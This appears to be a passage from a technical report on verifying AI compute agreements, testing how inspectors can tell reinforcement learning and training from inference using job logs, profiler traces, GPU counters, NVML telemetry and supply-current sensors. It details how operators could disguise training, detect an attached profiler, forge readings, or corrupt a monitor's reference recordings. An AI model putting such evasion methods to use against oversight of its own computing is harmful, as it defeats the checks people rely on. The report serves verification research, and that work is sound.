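Generation often takes more time than training. *DORA* (2026) puts it at 50 to 80% of each step, and *ReFlow* (2026) cites around 80%. The share of GPUs that operators assign to generation varies more. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a test of verl with 40 GPUs generating and 32 training, while Piché and colleagues used fewer GPUs for generation than for training.

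| Run or test | Generation's share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 82% | Arithmetic operations | Jaghouar and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-3 | 73% | Servers | Senghaas and colleagues |
| Models acting over several turns | Over 70% | Time | Gao and colleagues |
| verl with separate pools | 56% | GPUs | *OrchestrRL* |
| 744-billion-parameter model on Miles | 50% | GPUs | RadixArk |
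| PipelineRL | 38% | GPUs | Piché and colleagues |
| Eight workloads on verl, taking turns | 32–71% | Time | Yang and colleagues |

The length of the answers explains some of this variation. In Yang and colleagues' tests, generation took 32% of the time when answers to programming problems averaged 70 tokens, and 70% when a reasoning model's answers averaged 9,405 tokens. But generation took 71% in a test with answers of only 658 tokens, so the hardware and the model matter too.

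The INTELLECT-2 figure is surprisingly high for a count of operations. Training on a token takes at least three times as many operations as generating it, so the volunteers would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for every token the trainer used. The project did discard many rollouts, but the figure may partly reflect the capacity of the volunteers' GPUs rather than the operations they performed.

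GPU-hours are an unreliable measure of how computing is split between generation and training. On H100s, Yang and colleagues found that the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, were active 10% of the time during generation and 56% during training. A generation pool may therefore use most of the GPU-hours but do less than half of the arithmetic.

### Labelling a run that is 80% generation

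Suppose the sixty-day job on 512 servers is a reinforcement learning run for a 70-billion-parameter model, with 410 servers generating and 102 training. The table applies Yang and colleagues' activity figures to both pools.

| | Generation pool | Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,280 | 816 |
| GPU-hours | 4.72 million | 1.18 million |
| Share of GPU-hours | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated share of tensor-core activity | 42% | 58% |
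| Program in the job record | vLLM | Megatron |

A log that labels each job by its main program would put 80% of the GPU-hours under inference. If the operator submits everything as one job and labels it by where most of the GPU-hours went, the log would count the whole run as inference, even though its purpose is to change a model's weights. At the speed assumed earlier, the trainer alone would perform about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 17 times the European Commission's guide figure for a general-purpose model.

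Classifying the whole run as training is more accurate but can also mislead. An inspector who assumed that all 4,096 GPUs were training at normal speed would calculate $8.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, five times what the trainer did. The gap between this number and the compute implied by the declared training tokens could look like evidence of hidden work.

The most useful label would name the run's purpose and list each pool's GPU-hours separately. Every contributing job would carry the same run number. All GPU-hours spent on rollouts for the trainer would count toward a training limit, much as the European Commission counts the generation of synthetic data. The scheduler couldn't divide the hours on GPUs shared with customers, so the operator would need the serving engine's records of how many tokens each model processed.

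This label would also give a dishonest operator a convenient excuse, because 4.72 million GPU-hours of declared rollouts could hide a second training run. An inspector could test the claim by comparing the two pools:

1. Training takes about $6N$ operations per token, or $4.2 \times 10^{11}$ for this model. The trainer can therefore process about 4 trillion tokens in sixty days.
2. If the trainer uses each generated token once, the generation pool has to supply the same 4 trillion tokens.
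3. Spread over 3,280 GPUs, this is about 240 tokens per second from each.

The inspector could then measure how fast the declared engine generates on the same hardware with answers of similar length. If it generates 1,000 tokens per second, about three-quarters of the pool's time remains unexplained. Discarded rollouts, long prompts and time spent waiting for a sandbox are all plausible explanations, so the operator should have to keep counts of them. Miles already reports how many groups of rollouts it drops at each step because they are too old or generation failed.

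### Signs of the training loop

New weights arriving at a serving engine are probably the clearest sign of reinforcement learning. Sheng and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model requires transferring 140 GB at every step. At INTELLECT-3's step time of 25 minutes, the sixty-day run would update its servers about 3,460 times, while an ordinary service can keep the same weights for weeks.

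The software may record these updates under obvious names. PipelineRL's servers accept a command called `request_weight_update` alongside ordinary chat requests, and INTELLECT-3's accept one called `update_weights`. INTELLECT-2 published a SHA-256 hash of each new set of weights so that volunteers could check their copies. A list of these hashes would be valuable to an inspector because it fixes the order and content of every version. An operator could easily rename a command or delete a log, but would still have to send the new weights to the engine.

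But the transfers can be much smaller than the model. Peng and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the weights changed between versions in the 2-byte format used for generation, because rounding hides most small updates. By sending only the changes, they cut each transfer for a 30-billion-parameter model from about 44.5 GB to under 3 GB. At the same ratio, the 140 GB transfer would shrink to about 9 GB. An adapter is smaller still. When generation and training share GPUs, the weights may never cross the network.

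Making the updates rare is harder for an operator. Rollouts from old weights eventually stop being useful, so INTELLECT-3 discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the model. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a small model learned just as well from rollouts generated with weights up to four steps old. In Piché and colleagues' tests of the conventional method, training was stable with 32 optimizer steps between rounds of generation but failed with 64. These limits come from particular models and tasks, and better algorithms could relax them. For now, though, leaving a generation pool without new weights for weeks would be a poor way to train.

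The optimizer state also has to be stored, though not always in GPU memory. In RadixArk's run of a 744-billion-parameter model, each of the 32 training GPUs needed about 279 GB of optimizer state, or 8.9 TB in total. This didn't fit on the GPUs, so the program kept it on disks inside the servers and loaded a piece at a time. CTRL keeps it in the servers' main memory. An inspector who relied on GPU memory readings or shared storage records could miss the optimizer state in both cases.

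Rollouts leave a distinctive record if the operator saves them. INTELLECT-2 stored them as files that included rewards, and INTELLECT-3 kept them on the cluster's shared storage. Training software may also save the probability of each token and the version of the weights that produced it. A chat service has little reason to keep these details together with a score. Some systems also save which parts of the model handled each token. RadixArk estimates that this data adds about 60 MB to a 32,000-token rollout.

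Request logs may show the same prompt 8 or 16 times in a row, because the training method compares attempts at one task. This is weaker evidence, since developers also repeat and score prompts when they evaluate a finished model. INTELLECT-3 ran its evaluations on the same servers as its rollouts. Repeated prompts suggest training mainly when the weights also keep changing.

A steady level of activity in the generation pool helps a little to distinguish reinforcement learning from serving customers. INTELLECT-3's orchestrator replaced finished rollouts immediately, so the number in progress stayed constant. Customers' requests rise and fall, and in a 24-hour Microsoft trace that Gao and colleagues examined, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number. A company processing a large batch of documents would also produce a steady load, but it wouldn't send results to a trainer and receive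 new weights. An inspector needs network records from both pools to see that exchange, because records from the generation pool alone may show only a server that receives files and answers requests.

### Whether the distinction will last

Some researchers think rules based on training are losing their value even where inspectors can recognize training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations applies to training and ignores inference. A developer can make a model more capable without changing its weights, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take $10^{26}$ training operations might need only $10^{24}$ if the developer uses more compute for inference. On this view, training thresholds are a useful first filter but aren't sufficient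 on their own.

Ansari's earlier taxonomy, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also notes that classifiers that recognize training become less accurate when an operator splits the work across several providers. Reinforcement learning is well suited to being split this way, since INTELLECT-2's volunteers could each generate rollouts without a fast connection to the others.

The engineering papers support a more optimistic view, although they aren't about inspections. However they arrange the GPUs, all of these systems calculate gradients, keep optimizer state and deliver new weights to the engine. Engineers have made these steps smaller and harder to see but haven't removed any. An inspector with access to both pools should still be able to establish that a model is being trained.

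These positions are compatible, because Ansari mainly asks whether training determines what a model can do, while the engineering evidence concerns whether anyone can tell that training happened. A treaty that forbids new weights above a certain scale could still rely on the distinction between training and inference. A treaty that limits capability would also need rules for inference, which may be no easier to enforce. Ansari assessed 20 possible mechanisms for governing inference and rated none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

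For reinforcement learning, a treaty could count as training any GPU-hour that contributes to a weight update, whichever program used it. The hardest case would be a service that learned continually from its customers' conversations, because the same answer would be both a product and training data. The inspector would have to decide how much of the service's computing to count. ROSE doesn't learn this way, since its customers and its rollouts use different models.

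## Experiments with profiler traces and GPU counters

The gradients and weight updates that define training happen on the GPU, however an operator labels or arranges its jobs, and engineers already have tools for monitoring GPU work. Profilers list the kernels a program launches. Hardware counters show how many instructions each kernel ran and how much data it moved to and from memory, while telemetry gives only general readings such as power. Researchers have tested what each kind of data shows about a workload, mostly in short runs on a few GPUs.

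### What a profiler records

A program launches kernels through NVIDIA's driver. CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for building profilers, lets a tool record each kernel's name, start and end times, and number of threads. PyTorch Profiler uses CUPTI and links each kernel to the PyTorch operation that launched it. It can also record the shapes of each operation's inputs, such as 8,192 rows by 4,096 columns for a matrix. These shapes come from PyTorch rather than the GPU, so a modified copy of PyTorch could supply false ones.

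Chakra, a trace format from MLCommons, stores a program's operations as a graph. Each node is a calculation, a memory operation or a transfer between GPUs, and the links show which operations had to wait for others. An inspector could use the graph to see that a weight update waited for an exchange of gradients, which is less clear from a plain list of kernels.

Of NVIDIA's two main profilers, MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* recommends Nsight Systems for seeing how kernels, copies and communication overlap in time, and Nsight Compute for seeing what happens inside one kernel. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, Nsight Compute inserts its measurement libraries into the program's own process and intercepts its calls to the driver. XALT tracks programs on supercomputers in a similar way, and both tools are weak as evidence because they run alongside software that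 the operator controls.

### One training step

The NVIDIA configuration described earlier, with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, makes a convenient example. Each of its eight GPUs processes 8,192 tokens per step. In every layer, the program multiplies a matrix $X$ of token values (8,192 × 4,096) by a weight matrix $W$ (4,096 × 16,384):

$$Y = XW$$

On the way back, the program has the gradient of the loss with respect to $Y$, written $G_Y$, and needs two more multiplications:

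$$G_X = G_Y W^\top, \qquad G_W = X^\top G_Y$$

The backward pass uses two matrix multiplications. The first computes the error to pass to the previous layer, and the second computes the gradient for the weights. Each takes $2 \times 8{,}192 \times 4{,}096 \times 16{,}384 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$ operations, the same as the single multiplication in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

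The table gives rough times for the whole step, assuming H100s that perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, read memory at 3.35 TB per second and send data to each other at 450 GB per second.

| Stage | Work for each GPU | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | One multiplication per weight matrix, plus attention | 0.26 seconds |
| Backward pass | Two multiplications per weight matrix, plus attention | 0.53 seconds |
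| Gradient exchange | Combining 12.9 GB of gradients across the GPUs | 0.025 seconds, mostly during the backward pass |
| Optimizer | Updating one-eighth of the 6.44 billion weights | 0.007 seconds |
| Weight exchange | Collecting the other GPUs' updated weights | 0.025 seconds |

The optimizer takes less than 1% of the time, but its kernels are easy to recognize in an ordinary trace because they do very little arithmetic on each number and touch every weight exactly once per step. The whole sequence of kernels then repeats almost unchanged, 100,000 times in this example.

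### Prompt processing and token generation

A server running the same model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the multiplication $XW$ has the same shape as in training and takes just as long, so a trace of this phase looks like a training forward pass.

The server then generates the answer one token at a time. If it handles 64 requests together, $X$ has only 64 rows, but the GPU still must read all of $W$. It performs about 63 operations per byte moved, compared with about 2,300 in training. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so memory speed limits generation and arithmetic speed limits training. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) describes the same contrast between the "fat" multiplications of training and the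 "skinny" ones of generation.

A server running standard software can't easily avoid this difference. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) examined the kernels of a vLLM server and found that generation had too few rows to fill the GPU's matrix units, whichever block size NVIDIA's matrix library used.

The balance between the phases depends on the task. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) profiled five kinds of request, including summarizing texts of about 8,000 tokens and writing long stories. Some companies process prompts on separate servers, and a trace from one of those servers would contain large forward passes throughout and very little generation.

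Rahman and Tajdari measured how often work other than training could be mistaken for it. They ran 286 configurations of such work on an H100 and calculated each one's ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio was within the range for training. Generation stayed outside the range because it is limited by memory, but prompt processing could match training almost exactly. An inspector therefore has to look for the backward pass and the weight update, because heavy arithmetic alone is weak evidence of training.

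### What survives new names and fused kernels

Kernel names are the easiest part of a trace to read and to change, and they can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. In AMD's *When a Faster Kernel Doesn’t Speed Up Serving*, engineers switched part of a serving program to 8-bit numbers. Two new categories of kernel appeared in the trace and used about 8.6 seconds of GPU time, more than the 7.6 seconds that the other categories saved. The engineers had to check the source code to confirm what the new categories were.

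Fusing kernels removes more information because a single entry then covers several operations. Some training programs apply each weight update during the backward pass, so they have no separate optimizer stage.

| Feature of a training step | After renaming | After fusing |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel names | Lost | Mostly lost |
| Number and order of kernels | Unchanged | Changed |
| Total matrix arithmetic | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged |
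| Memory traffic | Unchanged | Often lower |
| Gradients exchanged between GPUs | Unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| Regular repetition | Unchanged | Usually unchanged |

The total amount of arithmetic remains as evidence because the program can't update $W$ in the usual way without calculating $G_W$, but the inspector can use it only if they know how many tokens the program processed. Three forward passes take about as much arithmetic as one training step, so a server that processes three times as many prompt tokens as a training run could reach the same total.

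Adapters weaken even this sign, because a program that leaves $W$ fixed still has to compute $G_X$ to pass the error back but not $G_W$. The main part of the step then has two large multiplications instead of three.

Memory use is also not a fully reliable sign of training. A training program has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass, so its memory use could rise and fall during each step. ML Memory Profiling Group's *Intro to LLM* compares two training programs and finds that one allocates memory as needed, while the other reserves a single block for all the intermediate results. The second program's memory use would look constant from outside.

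### Checking a model's size from counters

Counters can also test specific claims about a model. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to oversee a model from its effect on the hardware while protecting the model's privacy. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the method identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, using 24 Nsight Compute counters for each kernel.

The project's published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a somewhat different task, which is to check whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as claimed. A customer paying for a large model might want to check the minimum size, in case the provider is secretly running a smaller one. The software searches for a model size that would contradict the claim but still fit the measured counters, and rejects the claim if it finds one.

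The tests set the claimed limit 25% above or below the model's real size and used three types of GPU, including the H100. Some tests split the model's multiplications into smaller pieces to see whether a large model could pass as a small one. All the tests involved inference, so the 87 to 93% doesn't measure how well counters distinguish inference from training. Size checks could still help with an agreement that allowed operators to serve only models below a certain size.

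### Detecting altered computation

An inspector who has approved a program might want to know whether the GPU is still running it. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a related problem, in which an attacker tampers with somebody else's GPU program.

1. The monitor records counters while a trusted copy of the program runs. These recordings serve as the reference.
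2. Small marker kernels run before and after each real kernel. They use an instruction that is rare in ordinary programs, so the monitor can find the boundaries.
3. When the program runs again, the monitor compares each section with its reference. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match.
4. Four mismatches in a row raise an alarm.

In one test, an attacker skipped layers of a neural network. A normal run of the small network CifarNet had eight kernels, and the second was visibly missing after the attack. Across four networks, the method caught 95% of the altered runs and wrongly flagged 2% of the normal ones. For programs that an attacker had redirected to other code, it caught 96% but had a higher false-alarm rate of 9%. A sorting program with very short kernels had the highest false-alarm rate, 25%, because the monitor collected fewer than 20 readings per kernel.

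The same approach might catch an attention kernel that had started to calculate gradients, since the extra work would change its counters. But the four networks tested were all vision models, far smaller than a modern language model, and their inputs don't vary in length as a chat service's do. Almusaddar and colleagues also assume that the counters are genuine and that the attacker is an ordinary remote user. If the operator were the suspect, it could alter the counters or include the forbidden work in the reference recording.

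### The cost of detail

Collecting detailed counters slows programs down because a GPU can count only some events at once. Almusaddar and colleagues found that NVIDIA's tools restrict which events can be measured together, so Nsight Compute often has to run a kernel several times to collect them all.

| Method | What it records | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| NVML, once a second | Nine general readings per GPU | Not measurable (Rahman and Tajdari) |
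| Proposed ShadowScope circuits inside the GPU | Counters for each section of a program | 4.6% on average (Almusaddar and colleagues) |
| Nsight Compute, as in Wave | 24 counters per kernel | 1,200–5,300% (Rahman and Tajdari) |

Continuous profiling with CUPTI falls somewhere in between. Polar Signals' *Open-Source Low-Overhead NVIDIA CUDA PC Sampling* (2026) presents a profiler that times kernels and samples which instructions are running. The company considers the profiler's overhead low enough for production systems, but it sells a service based on the profiler, so an inspector would want independent measurements.

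A full trace would also be hard to store. If each of the 4,096 GPUs in the sixty-day job launched 5,000 kernels per step, with a step every four seconds, the trace would have about 26 trillion entries, compared with about 190 billion NVML readings.

Even Nsight Compute would be practical if it profiled only a sample of steps. The 0.8-second step in the example would take 10 to 43 seconds under the profiler, so profiling one randomly chosen step an hour would take up about 1% of the running time at most. However, a program can probably detect an attached profiler, because the profiler loads its libraries into the program's process. A program designed to deceive could then run only acceptable work during that step.

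### Recognizing training from nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested how much an inspector could learn from the easiest data to obtain, the nine NVML readings. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200.

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Vision models, language models of up to 70 billion parameters, adapters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training that tries to look like something else |
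| Inference | 352 | Language models of up to 671 billion parameters, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Simulations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle GPUs |

The software cuts the readings into 30-second windows and summarizes each one as 166 numbers, including averages, variation and how regularly the power draw repeats. A random forest with 400 trees then classifies the window as training or not. In the version recommended for practical use, one forest first classifies the work as machine learning or not, and a second classifies it as training or not. The second forest uses how the readings change over time rather than absolute levels of power and memory, which differ between GPUs and are easier to imitate.

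At one reading per second, the monitor should show the four-second steps of the sixty-day job but not the 0.8-second steps in the worked example, which would repeat faster than it takes readings.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the windows from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run together when they split the data, so no test window came from a run used to train the classifier. When the classifier was trained on eight of the nine GPU models and tested on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center GPUs.

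A false-alarm rate of 3% is still high for a large cluster. If 4,096 GPUs were all really running inference, the classifier would flag about 125 of them every half-minute. An inspector could raise the threshold or wait for repeated alarms from the same job. Waiting would help less if some inference programs consistently resembled training, because the same GPUs would keep setting off the alarm.

### Disguised training

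The 98.2% covers nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones, but the classifier had usually been trained on other runs that used the same disguise. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari grouped all the disguises into 20 families, removed one family at a time from the training data and measured how well the classifier detected the missing family. They worked in five rounds, adding new disguises and then improving the classifier.

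| Category of disguise | Caught by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Caught when only this family was new |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the signs over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
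| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. It averaged 92% on families of disguises it had not seen, but an evader would choose the best disguise available. The lowest score, 43%, came from evaders who knew how the classifier worked and trained only an adapter. The classifier averaged 87% on similar disguises for training the whole model, which is the more relevant figure for an agreement that limits only large pretraining runs.

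Whether a 43% detection rate is good enough depends on how the misses are distributed. If the classifier flagged a random 43% of a long job's windows, the job would stand out clearly from honest work, where it flags 3%. But a disguise that works in one window will probably work in the next, in which case watching for longer adds little.

Disguises that leave less time for training also require more GPU-hours. A program that trained for 5% of the time would need twenty times as many, so the sixty-day job would take more than three years on the same machines. Rahman and Tajdari consider this unviable at the scale of frontier models. Less GPU time would be wasted if the operator spent the remaining 95% on work it wanted to do anyway, such as serving customers.

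They also argue that an operator can't hide the energy use of training, because training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. This does constrain the operator, but the monitor doesn't know how many tokens the GPU processed, so it would need the operator's token counts or some other evidence to know how much energy use to expect.

The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging, since every large training run needs many. Rahman and Tajdari think the classifier learned to recognize traffic between GPUs. If they are right, it detected that traffic indirectly, because none of the nine readings measures NVLink, which carries most of the traffic between GPUs inside a server. No test used more than eight GPUs, so the results don't cover the networks that connect servers in a large cluster.

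The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes. They had no separate category for reinforcement learning, and they didn't include a service with many simultaneous users or disguises built from custom GPU kernels, which a frontier developer would have the staff to write.

### Protecting the readings

All these results depend on genuine readings. If an operator used its control of the driver to return readings from an honest inference job while the GPU trained a model, the classifier would correctly label them as inference. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three things that hardware would have to protect:

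- The path from the sensors to the monitoring program, so that nobody can replace the values as the program reads them.
- The channel from the GPU to the inspector, with signatures that would also expose old readings sent again.
- The monitoring program itself, so that the operator can't swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Ordinary software cannot provide any of the three protections when the operator itself is under inspection. In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman acknowledges that an evader could insert false readings through weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries or the operating system, and plans a follow-up with physical sensors.

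*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes starting with GPU telemetry at publicly funded clusters around the world. It accepts that operators can forge the readings but argues that the work would help researchers develop shared verification tools. This seems reasonable for research, because operators of public clusters have little reason to forge readings and could provide the long, large runs that the experiments so far lack.

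### Testing a GPU without trusting its readings

Monfared and colleagues avoid the problem of false readings by not asking the GPU for any. The inspector sends it a puzzle and measures how long the correct answer takes. If the GPU is secretly busy, the answer should come late. They tried four kinds of puzzle:

- **Hash search.** The GPU tries inputs until the output of a hash function falls below a target. Each attempt uses a lot of memory.
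- **Repeated squaring.** The GPU squares a large number again and again. Each result depends on the previous one, so extra processors can't shorten the chain.
- **Matrix multiplication.** This uses the tensor cores, which do most of the work in AI models. In the tests, the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns.
- **Memory test.** The GPU has to keep a large block of random data in its own memory and calculate a hash from it at unpredictable times.

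The inspector needs to check the answers with little computation. For the matrix puzzle, Monfared and colleagues use Freivalds' algorithm. If the GPU returns $C$ as the product $AB$, the inspector picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and checks whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. A wrong answer passes one check with probability at most one-half, so it passes five independent checks with probability at most $1/32$.

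The duration of a single hash search is a poor measure of how busy the GPU is, because it depends heavily on luck. Search times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average over $n$ puzzles has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an inspector would need around 100 puzzles to detect a 20% slowdown with reasonable confidence. Repeated squaring gives much more consistent times.

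All four methods responded to language models running on the same GPU, and larger models generally delayed the answers more. In the memory test, the block took up 60 GB on an H100, and moving it to the server's main memory added more than 350 milliseconds to the response. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block out of GPU memory, which visibly delayed the response.

The three calculation puzzles run continuously, so they use extra power and noticeably slow down legitimate work. The memory test has almost no effect on speed, but its 60 GB is most of the memory on a standard H100. The test would therefore be better suited to GPUs that an operator declares idle or reserves for small models than to GPUs serving a large model to customers.

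Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training, but the experiments don't show that it can. The competing programs were language models doing inference, so a late answer shows only that the GPU is busy, not what it is doing. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds and give no error rates. Their method also can't distinguish the GPU under inspection from another of the same model, so an operator with spare GPUs might use one to answer for another.

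## Experiments that test declarations against physical measurements

An operator that is hiding a training run would submit the same clean job log as an honest one, so a clean log on its own tells an inspector almost nothing. Bayes' rule makes this precise. To update the odds that the operator is hiding training, the inspector multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence $E$ is in each case:

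$$\frac{P(\text{hiding} \mid E)}{P(\text{honest} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{hiding})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{hiding})}{P(E \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator is dishonest, or odds of 1 to 9. If 95% of honest operators and 95% of dishonest ones would submit a clean log, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a clean log leaves the chance at 10%.

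The log becomes useful once it commits the operator to a claim that another measurement can contradict. Suppose it records 500 GPUs as idle overnight, and the inspector has a power meter on their supply. Assume the meter reading would match an honest log 98% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. If the reading matches, the likelihood ratio for a false log is 0.10/0.98, and the inspector's suspicion falls from 10% to about 1%. If it doesn't match, the ratio is 0.90/0.02, or 45, and the suspicion rises from 10% to 83%. Without the log, the mismatched reading would show only that the GPUs used electricity overnight, which breaks no rule.

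An inspector can multiply the likelihood ratios from two sources only if the sources are independent. Job logs and telemetry from the GPU's driver aren't, because the operator controls both. Suppose that honest operators always pass both checks, half of dishonest operators can produce a convincing log, and half can produce convincing telemetry. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.25, which cuts the suspicion from 10% to 2.7%. But an operator skilled enough to fake the log would probably make the telemetry match it. If 95% of those who fake the log also fake the telemetry, the true ratio is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the suspicion falls only to 5%. The error grows with each added record. Multiplying the ratios for ten such records would reduce the suspicion to about 0.01%, even though one skilled forger could have written all ten.

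The inspector's own sensor is much closer to being independent. Unless someone tampers with it, the operator can change its readings only by changing what the hardware does.

### Recognizing training in the supply current

Gargiulo tested such a sensor on one H200, an Nvidia data-center GPU. A current probe clamped around the GPU's power cable recorded 930 traces of five seconds each, at about 10 million readings per second. Of these, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of computing unrelated to AI, such as sorting and Fourier transforms. The AI work used 17 publicly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

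Two random forests decided whether a trace was AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. They correctly classified 97% of traces from models absent from their training data, with an average F1 score of 0.955. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. A slower probe would also work, since accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 readings per second.

The optimizer update makes training easy to recognize. Memory speed limits this stage, so the GPU draws less current than during the forward and backward passes, and the trace has a short, deep dip that inference lacks. However, the inference traces cover only prompt processing and contain no token generation, so the 97% doesn't cover the phase in which a server writes its answers.

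Gargiulo then disguised training in four ways and recorded 170 traces of each. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of disguised training that the detector caught. It also shows how much the disguises slowed training on four of the models.

| Disguise | Detector trained on ordinary work | Detector also trained on the other three disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
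| Splitting the optimizer update into small pieces | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing in decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Training only an adapter, with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

In the adapter disguise, the optimizer update took up only about 1% of each recording. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in current raised detection to 98–100%. The rule flags a trace if the current, averaged over 20 milliseconds, falls far enough below its usual level and most of the signal in the dip is below 10 kHz. Gargiulo chose the cutoff so that the rule would raise no false alarms on the original recordings, but it raised some on recordings held back for testing. The rule also targets one known trick, so a different trick might need another rule.

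### Checking the current against the declaration

If a monitor is trained only on permitted work, its designers don't need to anticipate every way someone might cheat. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested such a monitor on 23.4 hours of current measurements from a single H200, recorded over 62 runs. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

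1. The software cuts the current into five-second windows and describes the shape of each with 25 numbers. These don't depend on how large the current is.
2. An isolation forest learns from windows of declared work. It splits the data at random and measures how quickly a window separates from the others. An unusual window separates after a few splits and gets a high score.
3. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold, at the score that 5% of their windows exceed.
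4. The monitor scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five in a row exceed the threshold.

Kimpson disguised training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it beside inference as a second program, varying the timing of its steps, padding it, and lowering the GPU's power limit. The model had been given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows from each disguise. In recordings from a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The median delay before a new alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

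The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during token generation, but the test included only 28 minutes of token generation, so the true rate could be as high as 6.3 alarms per hour. The test day included no declared prompt processing. The margin for detecting training was also thin. Windows from the hardest-to-detect disguise scored as low as 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. Kimpson didn't test whether an operator could fool the monitor by adjusting the disguise.

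An alarm from this monitor means the GPU did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but isn't proof of a violation.

Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo's detectors from the original recordings and tested them on the new ones. The version that had learned from disguised training labelled all the declared prompt processing as training. The version that hadn't missed one of the runs in which training ran alongside inference. The two sets of recordings differ in sampling rate and filtering, so the test isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that an inspector can't assume a classifier trained in one place will be reliable in another.

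### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's approach depends on good reference recordings, some to train the model and others to set its threshold. Kimpson changed each set to see what would go wrong.

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Token generation only, in both parts | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
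| Model learns token generation only; idle time helps set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| 18 windows of training added to the threshold recordings | One run of training beside inference missed completely | Fewer windows flagged |
| 50 windows of training added to what the model learns from | Full fine-tuning missed completely | No increase in flagged windows |

If a kind of declared work is missing from both parts, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly while the GPU does that work. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspector can see that something is wrong. The last three cases are more dangerous because the monitor raises no alarm.

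Very little training was enough to corrupt the reference. The 18 windows total 90 seconds and made up 5% of the threshold recordings. Because the threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed, they raised it into the range of scores for training. The 50 windows that hid full fine-tuning total about four minutes.

An honest mistake could have the same effect as sabotage. In the third case, nobody recorded any training. The model had not been fitted to any data from idle GPUs, so it gave idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores for training.

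An inspector can test a monitor by running some training and checking whether the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the third case, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It wouldn't have exposed the 90 seconds of sabotage, because in that case the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training and missed only training that ran beside inference. The test therefore has to include training disguised as declared work, as closely as a real evader would disguise it.

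Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and spread it over several days. A reference from a single session flagged 29% of the token generation recorded on other days. But watching the recording isn't enough if nobody can tell what the GPU is running, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to solve. The inspector would need some other assurance of what is running during those few hours, for example by supplying the software.

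### Comparing claimed GPU-hours with an energy meter

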